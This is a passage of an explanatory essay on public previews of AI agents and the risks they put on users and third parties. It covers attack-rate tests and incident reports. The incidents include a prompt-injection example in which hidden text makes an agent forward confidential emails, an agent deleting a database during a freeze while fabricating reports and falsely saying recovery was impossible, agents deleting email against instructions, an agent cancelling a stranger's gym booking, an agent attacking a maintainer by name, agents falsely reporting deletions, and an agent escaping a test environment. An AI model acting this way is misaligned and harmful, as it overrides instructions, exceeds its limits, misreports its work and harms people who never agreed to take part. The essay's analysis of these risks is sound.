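# Public previews of AI agents and the people who bear their risks

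## Agent previews and the people they expose to risk

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a person's task by taking actions such as clicking, buying, sending or deleting. Developers often release agents first as previews, which are open to people outside the company but labelled experimental with a phrase such as "research preview" or "beta". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have both done this repeatedly since October 2024, arguing that real use reveals faults that internal testing misses. Those faults can also hurt people who never signed up, because agents work in shops, inboxes and shared files that belong to others, who may never have heard of the preview.

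### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A chatbot returns text and a person decides what to do with it, but an agent also acts. *Introducing Operator*, by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explaining the idea at the launch of Operator, the company's first agent: "You give them a task and they go off and do it."

*Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes how OpenAI's agent works in a loop. The software takes a screenshot and sends it to the model. The model uses this and earlier screenshots to choose the next step, then moves a virtual mouse or types on a virtual keyboard. The software then takes a new screenshot, and the loop repeats until the model judges the task complete or needs something from the user. Anthropic's first version worked similarly. *Developing a computer use model* explains that Claude counted pixels to find where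 to click. Because Claude saw a series of still images, it could miss a notification that appeared and disappeared between two of them.

A screen-reading agent doesn't need the website operator's cooperation, because it uses the buttons and forms that the operator built for people. Software has traditionally reached a site's functions through an API, a channel that the operator builds for other programs and can attach conditions to.

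How much an agent can do depends on whose accounts it can reach, and agents can now reach more of them. Claude's first computer-use setup ran on an isolated virtual machine in the cloud, Axios reported in *Bots venture beyond the text box*. The later Claude in Chrome works in the user's own browser, with their existing logins. ChatGPT's current cloud browser asks the user to sign in to a site once and keeps the session for later tasks until it expires, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. The cloud browser can keep working after the user closes their computer. An email that an agent sends from a logged-in account goes out under the user's name.

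### What the release labels commit a developer to

Each developer decides when to apply a label and when to drop it. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Operator* (2025) that a research preview "has limitations and will evolve based on user feedback". OpenAI thus warned users and said it intended to change the product, but it did not commit to any particular test, date or remedy. "Beta" means much the same. Anthropic used it in *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) for a feature that it called experimental and "at times cumbersome and error-prone". Anthropic released its browser extension first as a research preview and then as a beta, and admitted more users at each stage.

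The announcements come a little closer to a commitment about general availability, the stage at which the developer drops the experimental label and offers the product as finished. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Anthropic wrote that it had vulnerabilities to fix before general availability and wanted the success rate of attacks "much closer to zero", but it set no figure. OpenAI planned to bring Operator to more subscribers once it was "confident in its safety and usability at scale", a judgment it would make itself. Neither company promised in these announcements to tell websites or recipients about the preview, or to compensate them if it went wrong.

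An agent can still be risky after its preview ends. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, a help page from late 2026, does not label the product a beta but still calls it "risky". Computer use for software developers reached general availability in August 2026, and its documentation still warned that Claude will sometimes follow commands in web content over the user's instructions, as Mboizi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Expands Claude Computer Use With Browser Access, Skills and File Storage*.

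### The main previews since 2024

- October 2024: computer use, which let software developers direct Claude to operate a computer. Anthropic began with a public beta and ended it 22 months later, in August 2026, with *Build production agents with computer use*.
- January 2025: Operator, an agent with its own remote browser. OpenAI offered it as a research preview to US subscribers on its Pro plan and folded it into ChatGPT agent that July.
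- July 2025: ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) described it as in its early stages but did not call it a preview. OpenAI has since withdrawn it, and the help page *ChatGPT agent* sends users to a successor, ChatGPT Work.
- August 2025: Claude for Chrome, later Claude in Chrome, a browser extension. Anthropic started with a research preview for 1,000 subscribers, moved to a beta in November, and opened that beta to every paid plan on 18 December, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*. General availability followed in August 2026.
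- October 2025: agent mode in ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) offered this mode "in preview" to paying subscribers. OpenAI scheduled the whole browser to stop working on 9 August 2026, as it explained in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*.
- January 2026: Claude Cowork, which reads, edits and creates files in folders that the user selects. The research preview that Anthropic announced in *Cowork* lasted until April, when *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* brought general availability.
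- March 2026: computer use on the user's own desktop, through Cowork and the programming tool Claude Code. Anthropic introduced this research preview in *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026).
- April 2026: workspace agents, which an organisation's staff can build and share inside ChatGPT. They launched in research preview, James (2026) reported in *ChatGPT workspace agents launch for business teams*, and OpenAI made them generally available on 22 May.
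- November 2026: Claude Meetings, which adds Claude to a Google Meet call. Anthropic's *Release notes* list it as a beta.

In late 2026, two of these, Claude Meetings and desktop computer use, still clearly carry an experimental label. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* describes desktop computer use as "in beta". The status of Claude in Chrome is less clear. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced it as a finished product on every paid plan, but Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* still describes it as "in beta in the Chrome browser". OpenAI's standalone previews are gone, and their functions have moved into ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI launched in July 2026 with *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work*. The only part OpenAI called a beta was a website-building feature.

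Preview labels are a poor guide to risk. Workspace agents spent about a month in preview, Cowork about three months, and Claude in Chrome a year. ChatGPT agent was never labelled a preview, although OpenAI acknowledged that its wider tools and larger audience made its overall risk higher than that of Operator, which had carried the label. An agent can also gain independence when the label is dropped. When Anthropic declared Claude in Chrome generally available, it let the agent act without the user's approval at every step, and automatic approval is now the default in the browser's side panel. Anthropic had strengthened its defences by then, and users can switch back to manual approval, but the websites and recipients the agent deals with have no such setting.

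### Who is at risk

| Group | What it can lose | Does it know that an agent is involved? | Has it agreed to anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User: gives the agent its task | Money, files, private data, control of accounts | Yes | Yes, the developer's terms |
| Account holder, where this is someone other than the user | Confidential data, money, accurate records | Sometimes: an employer that switched the agent on knows, but one whose employee brought a personal subscription may not | Only if it enabled the agent or is itself a customer |
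| Website operator | Server capacity, income from orders and bookings that fall through, control over automated access | Sometimes, if it can detect automated traffic | Usually not, though some companies are the developer's partners |
| Recipient of a message, order, booking or payment | Time, money, stock, a table or appointment held for nobody | Usually not, unless someone discloses it | No |
| Others affected, such as people whose details appear in the user's inbox | Privacy, shared files | Rarely | No |

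Of all account holders, organisations that buy an agent for their staff are best placed to manage its risks. OpenAI left ChatGPT agent off by default in Enterprise workspaces, so an owner had to turn it on. When an employee signs a personal agent in to a work system, the employer depends on that employee's caution. Anthropic strongly advises against giving Claude in Chrome access to work accounts that hold sensitive company data, but only the user receives this advice.

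Some website operators did have a say. OpenAI launched its Operator agent in collaboration with DoorDash, Instacart, OpenTable and several other companies. It also explains how sites can allow its cloud browser and accepts that they may block it, but a site can make that choice only if it recognises the browser.

People whose information only appears on the screen are the easiest to overlook. Claude in Chrome takes screenshots of the tabs it works in, and Anthropic warns that these can capture private information "belonging to you or others". On the same help page, Anthropic advises against using the agent on sites that contain other people's personal information. Yet in its setup guide, it promotes the agent's built-in knowledge of Gmail, Slack and Google Calendar, and an inbox consists largely of messages from other people. A user who followed the advice strictly would have to give up some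 of the product's ordinary uses.

A developer can at least make sure people know that an agent is present. In Claude Meetings, the agent joins the call as a visible participant. But one person adds it, and the others have to object or leave if they don't want it there.

### Three sources of harm

An agent can make mistakes even when nobody intends harm. OpenAI's examples include a typo in an email, a wrong purchase and the permanent deletion of an important document, and the company recognised that such mistakes can hurt "the user or others". While Anthropic was recording its first demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long-running screen recording and lost the footage. Mistakes can also be hard for a user to foresee. In OpenAI's trials of January 2025, the agent found a suitable London concert hall in 8 of 10 attempts when the request specified the hours and pointed to the site's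 filters, but in only 3 of 10 with a less specific version of the same request.

An attacker can also take control of the agent, usually through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a page, email or file so that an agent that reads them follows the attacker instead of the user. In an example Anthropic gave in November 2025, a user asks Claude to go through recent emails and draft replies to any meeting requests. One email looks like an enquiry from a vendor but also contains white text on a white background, which the agent can read but the user cannot see. The text is an instruction to forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address before drafting the replies. If the attack works, the attacker receives the confidential emails without the user noticing, because the user still gets the drafts.

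The attack is possible because the model receives both the user's request and the vendor's email as input, and it can mistake the email for a legitimate instruction. Its victims include everyone who wrote to the user in confidence. Nolan (2025) reported that OpenAI had conceded that some attacks of this kind will probably persist. Willison went further in August 2025, saying he expected the whole idea of a browser extension that acts for its user to be "fatally flawed". He repeated this judgment in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025) on the day Anthropic announced its own extension. Anthropic's later tests found far fewer successful attacks, which is evidence against such a sweeping claim, but Anthropic still puts the risk above zero.

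An agent can do exactly what the user wants and still burden other people. OpenAI lists requesting quotes from businesses among the tasks for its cloud browser. Suppose a user who wants a new kitchen has the agent send detailed enquiries to thirty fitters. Every message is accurate and no attacker is involved. The user gets a good price, but twenty-nine firms have prepared quotes for a job they didn't get. A person could send the same enquiries by hand, but the time this takes normally limits how many they send.

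Developers have given this last kind of harm the least attention. When OpenAI launched Operator, it sorted the risks into misuse, model mistakes (including prompt injection) and "frontier risks" such as help with biological weapons. Misuse covered illegal or prohibited tasks, and asking for thirty quotes is neither. The safeguards leave the same gap. Claude in Chrome runs a classifier, a second model that checks each action before it happens and blocks those that do not match the user's request. This can stop a mistake or a hijacked agent, but the thirtieth enquiry does match the request. The classifier also looks for unsafe actions, but an ordinary enquiry is unlikely to count as one. A permission prompt, which asks the user to approve an action, does not protect the fitter either, because the user wants the quotes.

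### Two questions of legitimacy

Whether developers may learn about agents through public previews is a separate question for users and for third parties (anyone affected who is neither the developer nor a user).

Users chose the product, had some warning and accepted the terms. The Next Web (2026) quoted OpenAI's James Sun crediting lessons from Atlas users who "took a leap of faith on a new browser". Their choice amounts to informed consent only if they heard and understood the relevant risks and agreed freely. Even if they did, whether it is fair to leave them with the losses remains a separate question.

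Third parties have not chosen to accept the risk, and a user cannot accept it for them. OpenAI described the Operator preview as a chance to learn "from our users and the broader ecosystem", and that ecosystem includes restaurants, shops and correspondents whom nobody asked. This raises the questions of whether anything other than their own agreement can justify the risk, and what the developer owes them in return.

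## What developers learn from public testing

### The case for early release

When a Claude model learned to use a computer in October 2024, Anthropic judged it "likely better to introduce computer use now" than to give the skill for the first time to a far more dangerous model later. That Claude model was at level 2 of the company's AI Safety Levels, and a model that could contribute to a catastrophe needs the stricter safeguards of level 3 or 4. Claude was also still bad at computer tasks, scoring 14.9% on OSWorld, a test on which people generally score 70–75%.

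The argument that low stakes justify a public preview weakens as models improve, and it no longer holds for previews that begin now. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had written complete exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw, in 245 of 250 trials. The public got the same underlying model, with extra safeguards, under the name Claude Fable 5.1.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the agent, describes how outside testers in twenty countries looked for ways around its safeguards. OpenAI advised them to avoid tasks that could do real harm, so they sometimes built imitation websites, databases and emails to attack. The company acknowledged that their findings might therefore miss the worst real-world risks, and gave this as its reason for starting with a small group of users whose activity it could watch closely.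 Anthropic likewise said of its browser extension that internal testing can't reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or the way malicious content turns up, and that attackers keep inventing new methods.

Developers are right that an agent has to meet real conditions at some point, but that doesn't determine how many people should be involved or whether they need to be members of the public at all. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) defends gradual release with a case in which only the company's own staff used the model.

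Anthropic added that the safety work was urgent because browser agents were inevitable and other companies were already releasing them. This reason depends on Anthropic sharing what it learns, because another release helps the users of a rival's agent only if the rival can learn from it. Anthropic did promise to share its lessons, and Willison credited it for devoting most of its announcement to the security risks. OpenAI has been less forthcoming. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.5, a model released in April 2026, covered prompt injection in a single section and used attacks the company already knew.

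### From a fault to a fix

If the vendor's email with instructions in white text works on a preview user's agent, someone has to notice before the developer can learn from it. The user may report odd behaviour through the feedback option in the chat, as Anthropic asks users of its extension to do, or the company's own monitoring may detect it. When a new attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to a growing library of attacks.

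Engineers use the library to train later models. During training, Claude encounters hidden instructions in simulated web pages and earns a reward for recognising them and refusing to follow them. Engineers also use the library to improve the software around the model, such as the probes that scan a page or email for likely attacks before Claude acts on it.

Developers also change permissions, sometimes by loosening them. Anthropic blocked the pilot version of its extension from financial sites, but the current version asks the user before accessing them.

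This process is weakest at the start, when someone has to notice a problem and report it. A good prompt injection gives the user no sign that anything went wrong. If it sends confidential emails to a stranger, the user's correspondents may eventually suffer for it, but they can't report it through a product they don't have. A kitchen fitter who has wasted an afternoon on a quote won't report it either, because the fitter doesn't know that an agent sent the enquiry. Developers are therefore likely to learn about faults that annoy their own users sooner than they learn about burdens on third parties.

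A report of a flaw also has to lead to a fix to be useful. In July 2026, security researchers who had already alerted Anthropic several times warned that attackers could still hijack its extension, according to *Claude’s AI assistant could be manipulated through browser extensions* (Udinmwen, 2026).

### The Claude for Chrome pilot

Anthropic published attack rates for its browser extension at each stage of release, so readers can check what the pilot added. For the pilot, the company recruited 1,000 Max plan subscribers through a waiting list. It wanted people who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and who did not use their computers for anything safety-critical or sensitive.

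The announcement included results from red-teaming, in which testers play the part of the attacker. Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, in a mode that skips most permission prompts. Without special defences, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one successful attack, an email posed as an employer's request to delete messages for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. With new defences, including better standing instructions for Claude and a ban on some categories of website, the success rate fell to 11.2%.

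A separate set of tests covered four types of browser-specific attack, such as instructions in invisible form fields, in a web address or in the title of a tab. The new defences cut the attacks' success rate from 35.7% to 0%.

Anthropic made these improvements before the pilot, using tests it ran without outside users. It found that its agent would delete a person's email on a stranger's instructions, and it cut the overall success rate of attacks by about half. It published the results in the same post that invited people to join the pilot.

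When the beta began in November 2025, Anthropic opened the extension to everyone on the Max plan and published a new comparison, this time using an automated attacker that combines known techniques and gets 100 attempts at each test environment. Replacing the safeguards from the pilot's launch with the new ones cut the share of attacks that got through from 7.6% to 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, the newest model, and from 10.7% to 2.0% for Sonnet 4, an older one. Because the older model also became much harder to attack, most of the gain came from the software around the model. Anthropic still called a rate of 1% a meaningful risk.

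Anthropic has not said how much the pilot's users contributed to this progress. In November it described work on training, classifiers and expert red-teaming. When it announced general availability in August 2026, it listed three sources for its library of attacks: its own automated attackers, outside red-teamers and "real-world monitoring". Only the monitoring could draw on users' sessions, and Anthropic didn't say how many attacks it had found that way or describe any of them. The mention of monitoring is therefore weak evidence that public exposure made the agent safer. The pilot may well have taught the company other things, such as which tasks people want a browser agent to do.

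### Attack rates since the pilot

The later rates with safeguards are much lower, but Anthropic changed the test along the way, so the rows below do not form one series.

| Published | Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded without safeguards | Attacks that succeeded with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Pilot version | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
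| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Red-teamers' attacks, 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Same test | 3.70% | 0% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Red-teamers' attacks, 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 2.64% | 0% |

The attacks had become stronger by July 2026, so the jump to 31.5% doesn't mean that Opus 4.8 was four times as vulnerable as Opus 4.5. Anthropic later retested Opus 4.5, with the best safeguards available in November 2025, against attacks from professional red-teamers. These attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time, compared with 1.4% in the November test. Other details of the test had also changed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Even so, when Anthropic opened the beta to every paid plan in December 2025, a skilled attacker probably had a much better chance of success than the published rate suggested, because that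 rate measured resistance to techniques Anthropic already knew.

The zeros in the table need the same caution. Anthropic warned in the safety report for Opus 5 that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security, although The Decoder reported that model's result as near-immunity within Anthropic's own software. In September, Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with attacks that red-teamers had developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, and that nobody had tailored to the newer one.

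Results were worse on coding tasks, where a stronger attacker was available. The security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. Its success rate against Fable 5.1 with probes on was 12.80%, compared with 2.05% for the previous version. Anthropic considers this attacker's advantages unrealistic, because it practises on the test scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each. In the run without probes, every successful attack came while Opus 4.8 was standing in for Fable 5.1, as it does when a safety filter blocks a request. But users of the product get the same stand-in. Anthropic announced the model's successor in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

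### How many users it takes to find a rare fault

A preview can reveal only the faults that occur while it runs. Suppose that a fault occurs with probability p in each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without seeing it is (1 − p)^n. A developer who wants to be 95% sure of seeing it at least once needs that chance to fall to 0.05:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is about 3/p when p is small.

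A fault that affects one task in 100 takes about 300 tasks to find, and a fault that affects one in a million takes about 3 million.

Developers can find common mistakes without public testing. Before launching Operator, OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 tasks like those it expected from users. The model made 13 mistakes, five of them hard to reverse or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI then had the agent ask for confirmation before such actions and estimated that its safeguards, mainly this one, cut the risk by about 90%. If that reduction held for the more serious mistakes, 1,000 users who each set one task a day would still have seen about 150 of them in 30 days, so keeping a preview small gives little protection against mistakes this common.

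Successful attacks are much rarer. Suppose each user's agent opens 20 pages a day and one page in 100,000 is malicious (both figures are invented for illustration). Suppose also that 11.2% of attacks succeed, as in Anthropic's tests before the pilot.

| | 1,000 users | 1 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Pages opened in 30 days | 600,000 | 600 million |
| Malicious pages among them | 6 | 6,000 |
| Successful attacks expected | about 0.7 | about 670 |
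| Time needed for a 95% chance of at least one | about 134 days | about 3 hours |

The smaller preview is far safer because few attacks on it succeed, which also means developers learn little about successful attacks. There is about an even chance that a whole month will pass without one. Developers can still learn something from failed attacks if the monitoring detects them.

The larger release provides its first lesson within hours, and no more attacks succeed along the way. After 3/p trials the expected number of successful attacks is three, however many users share the trials. But if the developer then takes a week to notice the attack and close the gap, a million users suffer about 157 further attacks, compared with 0.16 for 1,000 users. A wide release is thus much harder to justify when the developer can't detect and stop an attack quickly.

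Real attacks also depart from these assumptions. Criminals have little reason to set traps for an agent with 1,000 users, so a pilot probably encounters a less hostile web than the finished product will. Attacks are not independent either. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. Attacks on a popular agent could therefore come in bursts, with many victims before anyone responds.

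The same formula applies to the zeros in Anthropic's results. In September its testers made 10 attempts in each of 110 scenarios, and none of the 1,100 attempts got past the full safeguards. If those attempts had been independent, the true success rate could still have been as high as 3/1,100, or about 0.27%. In the invented example, that would mean up to 16 successful attacks a month among a million users instead of 670. Attempts within one scenario resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger.

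### Comparison with ordinary beta tests

Software companies have tested unfinished products on the public for decades. In a closed beta the company selects or invites the testers, and in an open beta anyone can join. Google launched Gmail as an invitation-only beta in 2004, later opened it to everyone, and kept the beta label until 2009, when it had many millions of users. Even then, a beta label was not a reliable sign of how mature a product was.

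Many companies also use staged rollouts. They send an update to perhaps 1% of users, watch for crashes and complaints, and then either continue the rollout or withdraw the update. Anthropic widened access to its extension in much the same way.

A staged rollout works because the company can reverse it. If a new version of a word processor crashes, the company restores the old one, and the tester has lost an hour's work. A developer can withdraw a faulty agent just as quickly, but can't recall the emails the agent has already sent.

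An ordinary beta, like an AI agent, can endanger people other than the person who chose to run it. A security hole in beta software can let a criminal take over the tester's computer and use it to send spam or attack strangers. Gmail, while still in beta, scanned incoming messages to select advertisements, and many of those messages came from people who had never signed up. A driver who tests a beta of driver-assistance software can put everyone else on the road at risk.

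Even given these examples, agents differ in degree from most beta software. A bug in such software usually affects outsiders only if someone exploits it. An agent affects them when it works as intended, because it is built to send messages, make bookings and buy things. Even with a badly written email program, a person normally decides what to send and to whom, and an agent can remove that check. The history of word processors therefore gives developers little support for testing agents in public. Email services and driver assistance are closer precedents, but they raise the same objection, that testing puts people at risk without their agreement.

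### Substitutes for public testing

The number of successful attacks depends on how often an agent encounters attacks and how often those attacks work. Developers need live use to measure how often agents encounter attacks, and to discover odd requests and new tricks that nobody had imagined. Laboratory tests are a far more efficient way to measure how often attacks work. Anthropic tried 123 attacks before its pilot began, while in the invented example, 1,000 users would need about 20 months to encounter that many.

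Copied websites make this efficiency possible. Testers can plant an attack on every page and repeat it as often as they like, and no real shop loses an order if the attack works. But the copies contain only the attacks that somebody thought to include. Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude had gone from test environments into the real systems of three organisations, shortly after OpenAI reported a similar breach at Hugging Face.

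Companies can learn from real use without involving the public by having their own staff test agents. Anthropic's employees used early versions of the extension to manage calendars, draft emails and handle expense reports. OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model built for very long tasks and saw failures that its tests had missed. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of single actions. It then replayed some of the earlier situations to check that the new safeguards caught more, and restored limited access. OpenAI presented the episode as support for gradual release, but it supports staff trials at least as strongly, since the company learned all this before expanding access. Employees are a narrow sample, though, because they know the technology's weaknesses and few of them use it as a shop owner or a pensioner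 would. Staff trials may also affect people outside the company, since employees' agents can send them messages.

Paid testers have the strongest record of finding attacks. Attacks from professional red-teamers got past Anthropic's November 2025 safeguards 16.7% of the time. Anthropic had already observed that human security researchers consistently outperform automated systems at finding creative attacks. Paid testers know the risks, and a developer can give them dummy accounts to attack. They are less useful for finding out how an agent misreads an ordinary user's vague request, because they are trying to break the agent.

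In a bug bounty, a developer pays outsiders for the flaws they find. SC Media reported that a public bounty for Claude Fable drew about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of effort. The bounty covered jailbreaks, which make a model break its own rules, rather than hijacked browser agents, but it gives an idea of the scale of public testing. By the 3/p rule, 100,000 independent attempts would probably reveal an attack that succeeds only three times in 100,000.

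Gray Swan runs public competitions in prompt injection and has built a shared test from 1,804 of the attacks that contestants submitted. The test covers several companies' models, so it allows comparisons that a single developer's preview cannot. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that an attacker given 15 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases. For most models from other companies, the rate was between 24% and 53%.

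These methods can inform a release only if developers use them beforehand. When Anthropic published its safety report on Opus 5 in July 2026, it was still setting up the live prompt injection bounty for that model.

Companies can also volunteer their websites, as Instacart and OpenTable did for Operator. The City of Stockton, whose technology director OpenAI quoted at the launch, hoped to learn from the preview how AI could make civic engagement easier. A willing site operator can create test accounts, watch the agent's traffic and cancel mistaken orders before anyone prepares them. But an OpenTable booking made without a test account still reaches a restaurant that may not have agreed to take part. Reputable partners are also unlikely to host the malicious pages that developers most need to learn about.

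## Cases in which agents harmed users and third parties

Most of what the public knows about harm from agents comes from victims' posts, press reports and a few companies' admissions. In the cases below, one agent was a coding company's commercial service, several ran on open-source software, and the most serious breaches began in internal tests. None of the cases involved the Anthropic and OpenAI previews described earlier, but they still matter for previews because a preview gives similar models similar access to accounts and data.

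### Users who lost data

In July 2025, an AI agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. Lemkin was using the agent to build an application and had declared a freeze, meaning it should change nothing. Fortune (2025) reported that the database covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to SFist (2025), Lemkin said the agent also fabricated reports and user data and claimed that recovery was impossible.

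That claim was false. SaaStr did recover the data, but Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. Replit promised him compensation. The company had used one database for previews, tests and the live application, but it then began to separate live data from development data and released this protection as a beta.

Lemkin had chosen the product and was openly experimenting with it, so he had accepted some risk. But TechTarget noted that Replit's website called the service "the safest place for vibe coding". (Vibe coding means describing a program to an AI model, which writes the code.) The executives and companies in the database had no part in the experiment, although the recovery probably spared them any loss. The system did not enforce the freeze, so it worked only as long as the agent followed it. Keeping live data in a separate database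 can protect it even when an agent ignores its instructions.

Summer Yue also told an agent to wait, and she knew the technology far better than most users. Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the user's computer and connects a model of the user's choice to email, files and messaging apps. After her agent had managed a low-stakes test inbox well for weeks, she connected her main inbox and asked what the agent would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". TechBriefly (2026) reported that it deleted more than 200 emails. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

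Yue suspected that the size of her main inbox was to blame. OpenClaw compresses earlier text when a long session fills the model's context window, and her instruction to wait may have disappeared in the process. She had already removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find, according to her reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, and still didn't know what she might have missed.

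Yue's experience supports the developers' argument that real use reveals faults that tests miss. The agent had worked well for weeks in one inbox before it failed in a larger one. But she lost her own correspondence in discovering the fault. Replit could offer its customer compensation, whereas Yue had installed open-source software herself and had no seller to turn to.

### Third parties who had agreed to nothing

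In April 2026 Andrew Bird, who lives in Melbourne, asked his OpenClaw agent to book his gym classes. The agent got around the gym's rules and reserved places months in advance. Bird then asked whether it could move him up the waiting list for an upcoming class. According to *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot in* (Tidy, 2026), the agent replied that it had tried cancelling the place of the person at the top of the list, and that this had worked. Bird had moved from fourth to third.

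Bird told the agent to undo the cancellation, but it couldn't. He then had it write a report on the flaw in the booking software that had let one customer cancel another's place. Information Age reported that the agent emailed a warning to the software's provider. Neither Tidy nor Information Age mentions anyone telling the displaced customer what had happened or giving the place back. That customer had joined a waiting list expecting people to move up it in order, and had no dealings with Bird, OpenClaw or the company behind the model.

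Bird hadn't ordered the cancellation either. He had asked whether something was possible, and the agent did it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government agency that advises the public on cyber security, noted that he hadn't explicitly approved the action and recommended that people review and approve what their agents do, particularly where other users may be involved. A permission prompt would probably have helped, since Bird said he had never meant to take anyone's place.

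The story became public only in August, and it rests largely on Bird's account and the messages from his agent that ABC News published. Bird runs a company that sells AI products, which made many readers suspicious. He has since deleted his blog post about the episode and declined a BBC interview. The Directorate relied on the ABC report, so its statement isn't independent confirmation. Tidy identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6, while Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that nobody had specified the exact model. Steinberger added that the latest models from leading companies usually refuse such things.

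Even if the story is accurate, the agent didn't create the flaw. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of information technology at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that the agent had simply found it faster than a person would. That still matters to the other customers, because few gym members would ever have looked for the flaw, and it did them no harm until someone's agent found it while trying to complete a task.

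An agent can also attack a person's reputation. In February 2026 an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, proposed a minor speed improvement to Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the library, closed the proposal, which was clearly the work of an AI model. Willison reported that the agent behind the account responded with a link to a blog post in which it accused Shambaugh by name of prejudice. The agent appeared to be running on OpenClaw.

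The exchange doesn't show whether the agent's owner told it to answer rejections this way or even knew about the post. As a maintainer of an open project, Shambaugh had agreed to deal with contributions from strangers and turn some of them down, but not to be publicly attacked for it. Taking down such a post is only a partial remedy, since others may have already read or copied it, and the target can't hold anyone responsible unless someone can trace the owner.

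Unwanted messages usually do less damage, because each recipient loses only the time it takes to read and delete them, but an agent can send them to many more people. In December 2025, agents in the AI Village, an experiment in which AI models pursue goals using their own computers, sent unsolicited emails.

### An experiment with six agents

Victims seldom see everything an agent did, but researchers who run the agents themselves can keep a full record. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) did so in *Agents of Chaos* with six OpenClaw agents. Two used Claude Opus 4.6 and four used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The researchers gave the agents email accounts, storage and isolated virtual machines, and put them on two Discord chat servers. Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and could change its permissions. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with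 the agents and tried to make them fail.

Five of the eleven case studies describe harm to people other than the owner.

| What led to the harm | What the agent did | Who suffered, apart from the owner |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher with no authority over the agent claimed to need its email records urgently | Handed over details of 124 emails, then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with the researcher | People who had written to the agent |
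| A researcher asked for the contents of a mailbox into which the team had put invented personal data | Refused a direct request for a social security number, but released the whole email that contained it | Other people whose private messages were in the mailbox |
| The agent wrote a public account of its first week | Named six researchers without their consent | The six researchers |
| A researcher persuaded the agent to follow a set of rules, then added a list of banned members | Removed people from the Discord server | The people it removed |
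| A researcher posed as the owner and made a false accusation against a named person | Emailed the accusation to its entire contact list | The person named, and recipients who complained of spam |

Only the third case began without an attempt to manipulate the agent. One of the six researchers objected to being named, then used the complaint to test how far the agent would go to make amends, rejecting each offer as too little. The agent deleted names and research descriptions from its stored notes and eventually agreed to leave the server. It also stopped responding to users who weren't involved in the dispute, until its owner told it to stay. Because a justified complaint can still be used to manipulate an agent, and satisfying one person may harm another, a developer can't protect third parties just by training agents to give in to complaints.

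Agents also gave false assurances. One researcher sent an agent a fictional password in confidence and later asked it to delete the email. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it reset its whole email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The reset cut off the agent's own access to the mailbox, but the email was still on the provider's server. Someone who asks another person's agent to delete private information can't rely on the agent's word that it has done so.

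The harm could spread from one owner's agent to another's. The agent with the manipulated rules sent a second agent a link to those rules without being asked, and it tried to persuade other agents to shut down. Outsiders could also harm an owner. At a researcher's request, two agents began answering each other's messages and continued for at least nine days. Ten emails with large attachments disabled one owner's email server.

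Shapira and colleagues also report attacks that failed. An agent rejected more than 14 versions of a request that used fake administrator commands, and it recognised malicious instructions hidden in an image. The researchers aimed to show that serious failures were possible and did not estimate how often they occur. Failures were more likely than in most commercial products because the agents had no restrictions on their tools and experts were trying to break the agents. People prompted most of the agents' actions, so the results are weak evidence about agents that work alone for long periods.

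The actual harm was small because the participants had volunteered and the most sensitive personal data was invented. But the same failures would be serious in an ordinary inbox, where the correspondents are clients, patients or relatives who don't know that an agent can read their messages or that a stranger might persuade it to pass them on.

### Breaches during internal tests

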